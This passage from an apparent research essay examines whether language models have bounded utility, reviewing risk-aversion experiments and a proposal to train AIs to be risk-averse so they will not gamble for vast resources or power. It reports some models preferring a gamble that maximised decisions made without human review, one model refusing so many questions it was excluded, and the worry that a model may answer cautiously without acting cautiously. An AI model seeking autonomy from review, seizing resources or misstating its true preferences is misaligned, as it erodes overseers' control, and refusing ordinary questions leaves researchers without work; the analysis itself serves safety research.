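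A model that accepts a sure $8.5 million instead of that gamble gives up 15 percent of the average payout to avoid the risk. The table shows roughly how much each model gave up. The last two columns convert this into ε, assuming that the model has no other money and is risk-averse only because of diminishing marginal utility.

| Model | Given up at $10 | Given up at $10 million | Implied ε at $10 | Implied ε at $10 million |
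|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | 0 | 0.6 |

Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4 percent of the average at every level. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the four larger models may have learned to be more cautious as stakes rise from people, who tend to do the same, or from safety training.

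Utility is bounded if ε stays above 1, but the last column does not establish that it does. A model with ε = 1 would give up 13.4 percent. The sure sums in the experiment were 2.5 percentage points apart, so the results for Opus 5 and Gemini are too close to 13.4 percent to show whether ε is above 1. Mikaelson and colleagues also stress that they did not separate a dislike of risk from diminishing marginal utility.

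In their wider set of tests, most newer models were closer than older ones to simply choosing the option with the higher average payout. Some did this even when the payout was not money. In one scenario, an AI system could accept a guaranteed number of decisions out of 100 to make without human review, or gamble on getting either 80 or 10. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and preferred it to a guaranteed 34. Claude Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 14 instead of the gamble, explaining that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake.

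These answers might mean that GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini value autonomy in proportion to its amount, or only that they treated the question as arithmetic. Opus 5's explanation may not be its real reason. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with different average returns and amounts of risk, and found that all twelve were risk-averse. This differs from the finding that many new models are nearly neutral towards risk, possibly because the two studies asked different questions. In the tests by Mikaelson and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini were also most cautious when investing for a pension fund. Buchanan and Foster also required an immediate one-word answer, which leaves a model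 less room to calculate averages.

They also found that changing the order of the options, or adding a clearly worse one, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. The models still ranked investments fairly consistently, but a researcher needs to know how strong their preferences are to find the shape of a utility curve.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) also reports that language models have coherent values, and examines the rates at which models trade one valued thing for another. A rate measured at the amounts compared does not show whether a model would stop caring about more of either thing at much larger amounts.

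### Why small gambles do not reveal a bound

The prizes in these studies are tiny compared with the resources a very powerful AI system might control. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, the largest prize was $100. Even a $10 million prize is less than many people already own.

Suppose the person with the open-ended cause can take 11.5 units for certain or a gamble with equal chances of a larger prize and nothing. They refuse the gamble unless the prize is more than about 99,000 units. Someone who cares only about comfort refuses it however large the prize. A researcher who offered only smaller prizes would see both people refuse every gamble, and might wrongly conclude that both had bounded utility.

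A bounded system can also look unbounded. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, recommends training systems towards the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the system's wealth in dollars. Utility approaches a ceiling of 1, and a higher α brings it there sooner. The system's attitude to a given gamble does not depend on how much it already owns. The table shows what three values of α would mean, using the same kind of gamble as Mikaelson and colleagues.

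| α | Wealth that gives 99% of possible utility | Given up at $1,000 | Given up at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $461 | 43% | 50% |
| 0.000001 | $4.6 million | 0.01% | 43% |
| 0.000000001 | $4.6 billion | almost nothing | 0.1% |

All three systems have bounded utility. The second would appear risk-neutral in any ordinary test at $1,000, yet it would prefer a sure $700,000 to an even chance of owning the whole universe. The third would appear risk-neutral even at $10 million.

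Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, which stayed close to neutral at every level, could therefore have a bound as distant as the third system's, or no bound at all. The three models that were already cautious at $10 do not fit Forethought's function. Under that function, a system that gave up 5 percent at $10 would give up almost half at $10 million, but Claude Opus 5 gave up only about 15 percent.

### Whether training could produce bounded preferences

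Forethought is cautiously optimistic that developers could train systems to be risk-averse in resources, for two main reasons. First, developers don't need to hit an exact value of α, since a wide range of values would make a system unwilling to gamble for vast resources. Second, risk aversion is easy to reward accurately. Once a trainer has chosen α, they can calculate which of two gambles the system should prefer, whereas people often disagree about whether an answer is honest or kind.

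Buchanan and Foster provide some support. They fine-tuned (further trained) an open model towards several chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices between investments then closely matched those levels. This shows that training can set a model's attitude to risk in the kind of choice it was trained on, but not that the attitude would carry over to a choice between obeying its developers and seizing power.

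There are reasons to doubt that values learned from humans would be bounded in resources. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios and close to neutral in most of the others, so its caution depended heavily on the situation. The models in *BioBlue* lost track of limits during long tasks. A system might also learn to give cautious answers to questions about gambles without acting cautiously.

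Forethought acknowledges that current training methods are imprecise, and that a system's real preferences may be messy and vary with context. It expects even a loose approximation to the function to help, as long as the system generally prefers a likely modest gain to a less likely enormous one. That seems reasonable if those messy preferences still level off, but not if they include even a very weak open-ended value.

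Suppose training produced Forethought's function with α = 0.01, plus a linear term that added 10^(−20) to utility for each dollar. The term would be far too small to notice in a gamble over millions of dollars. But if the system could gain resources worth more than 10^20 dollars, roughly a million years of the world's present output, it would choose a 50% chance of getting them over a guaranteed few thousand dollars. Training on ordinary sums could hardly remove the term, because the term would almost never change the system's answers.
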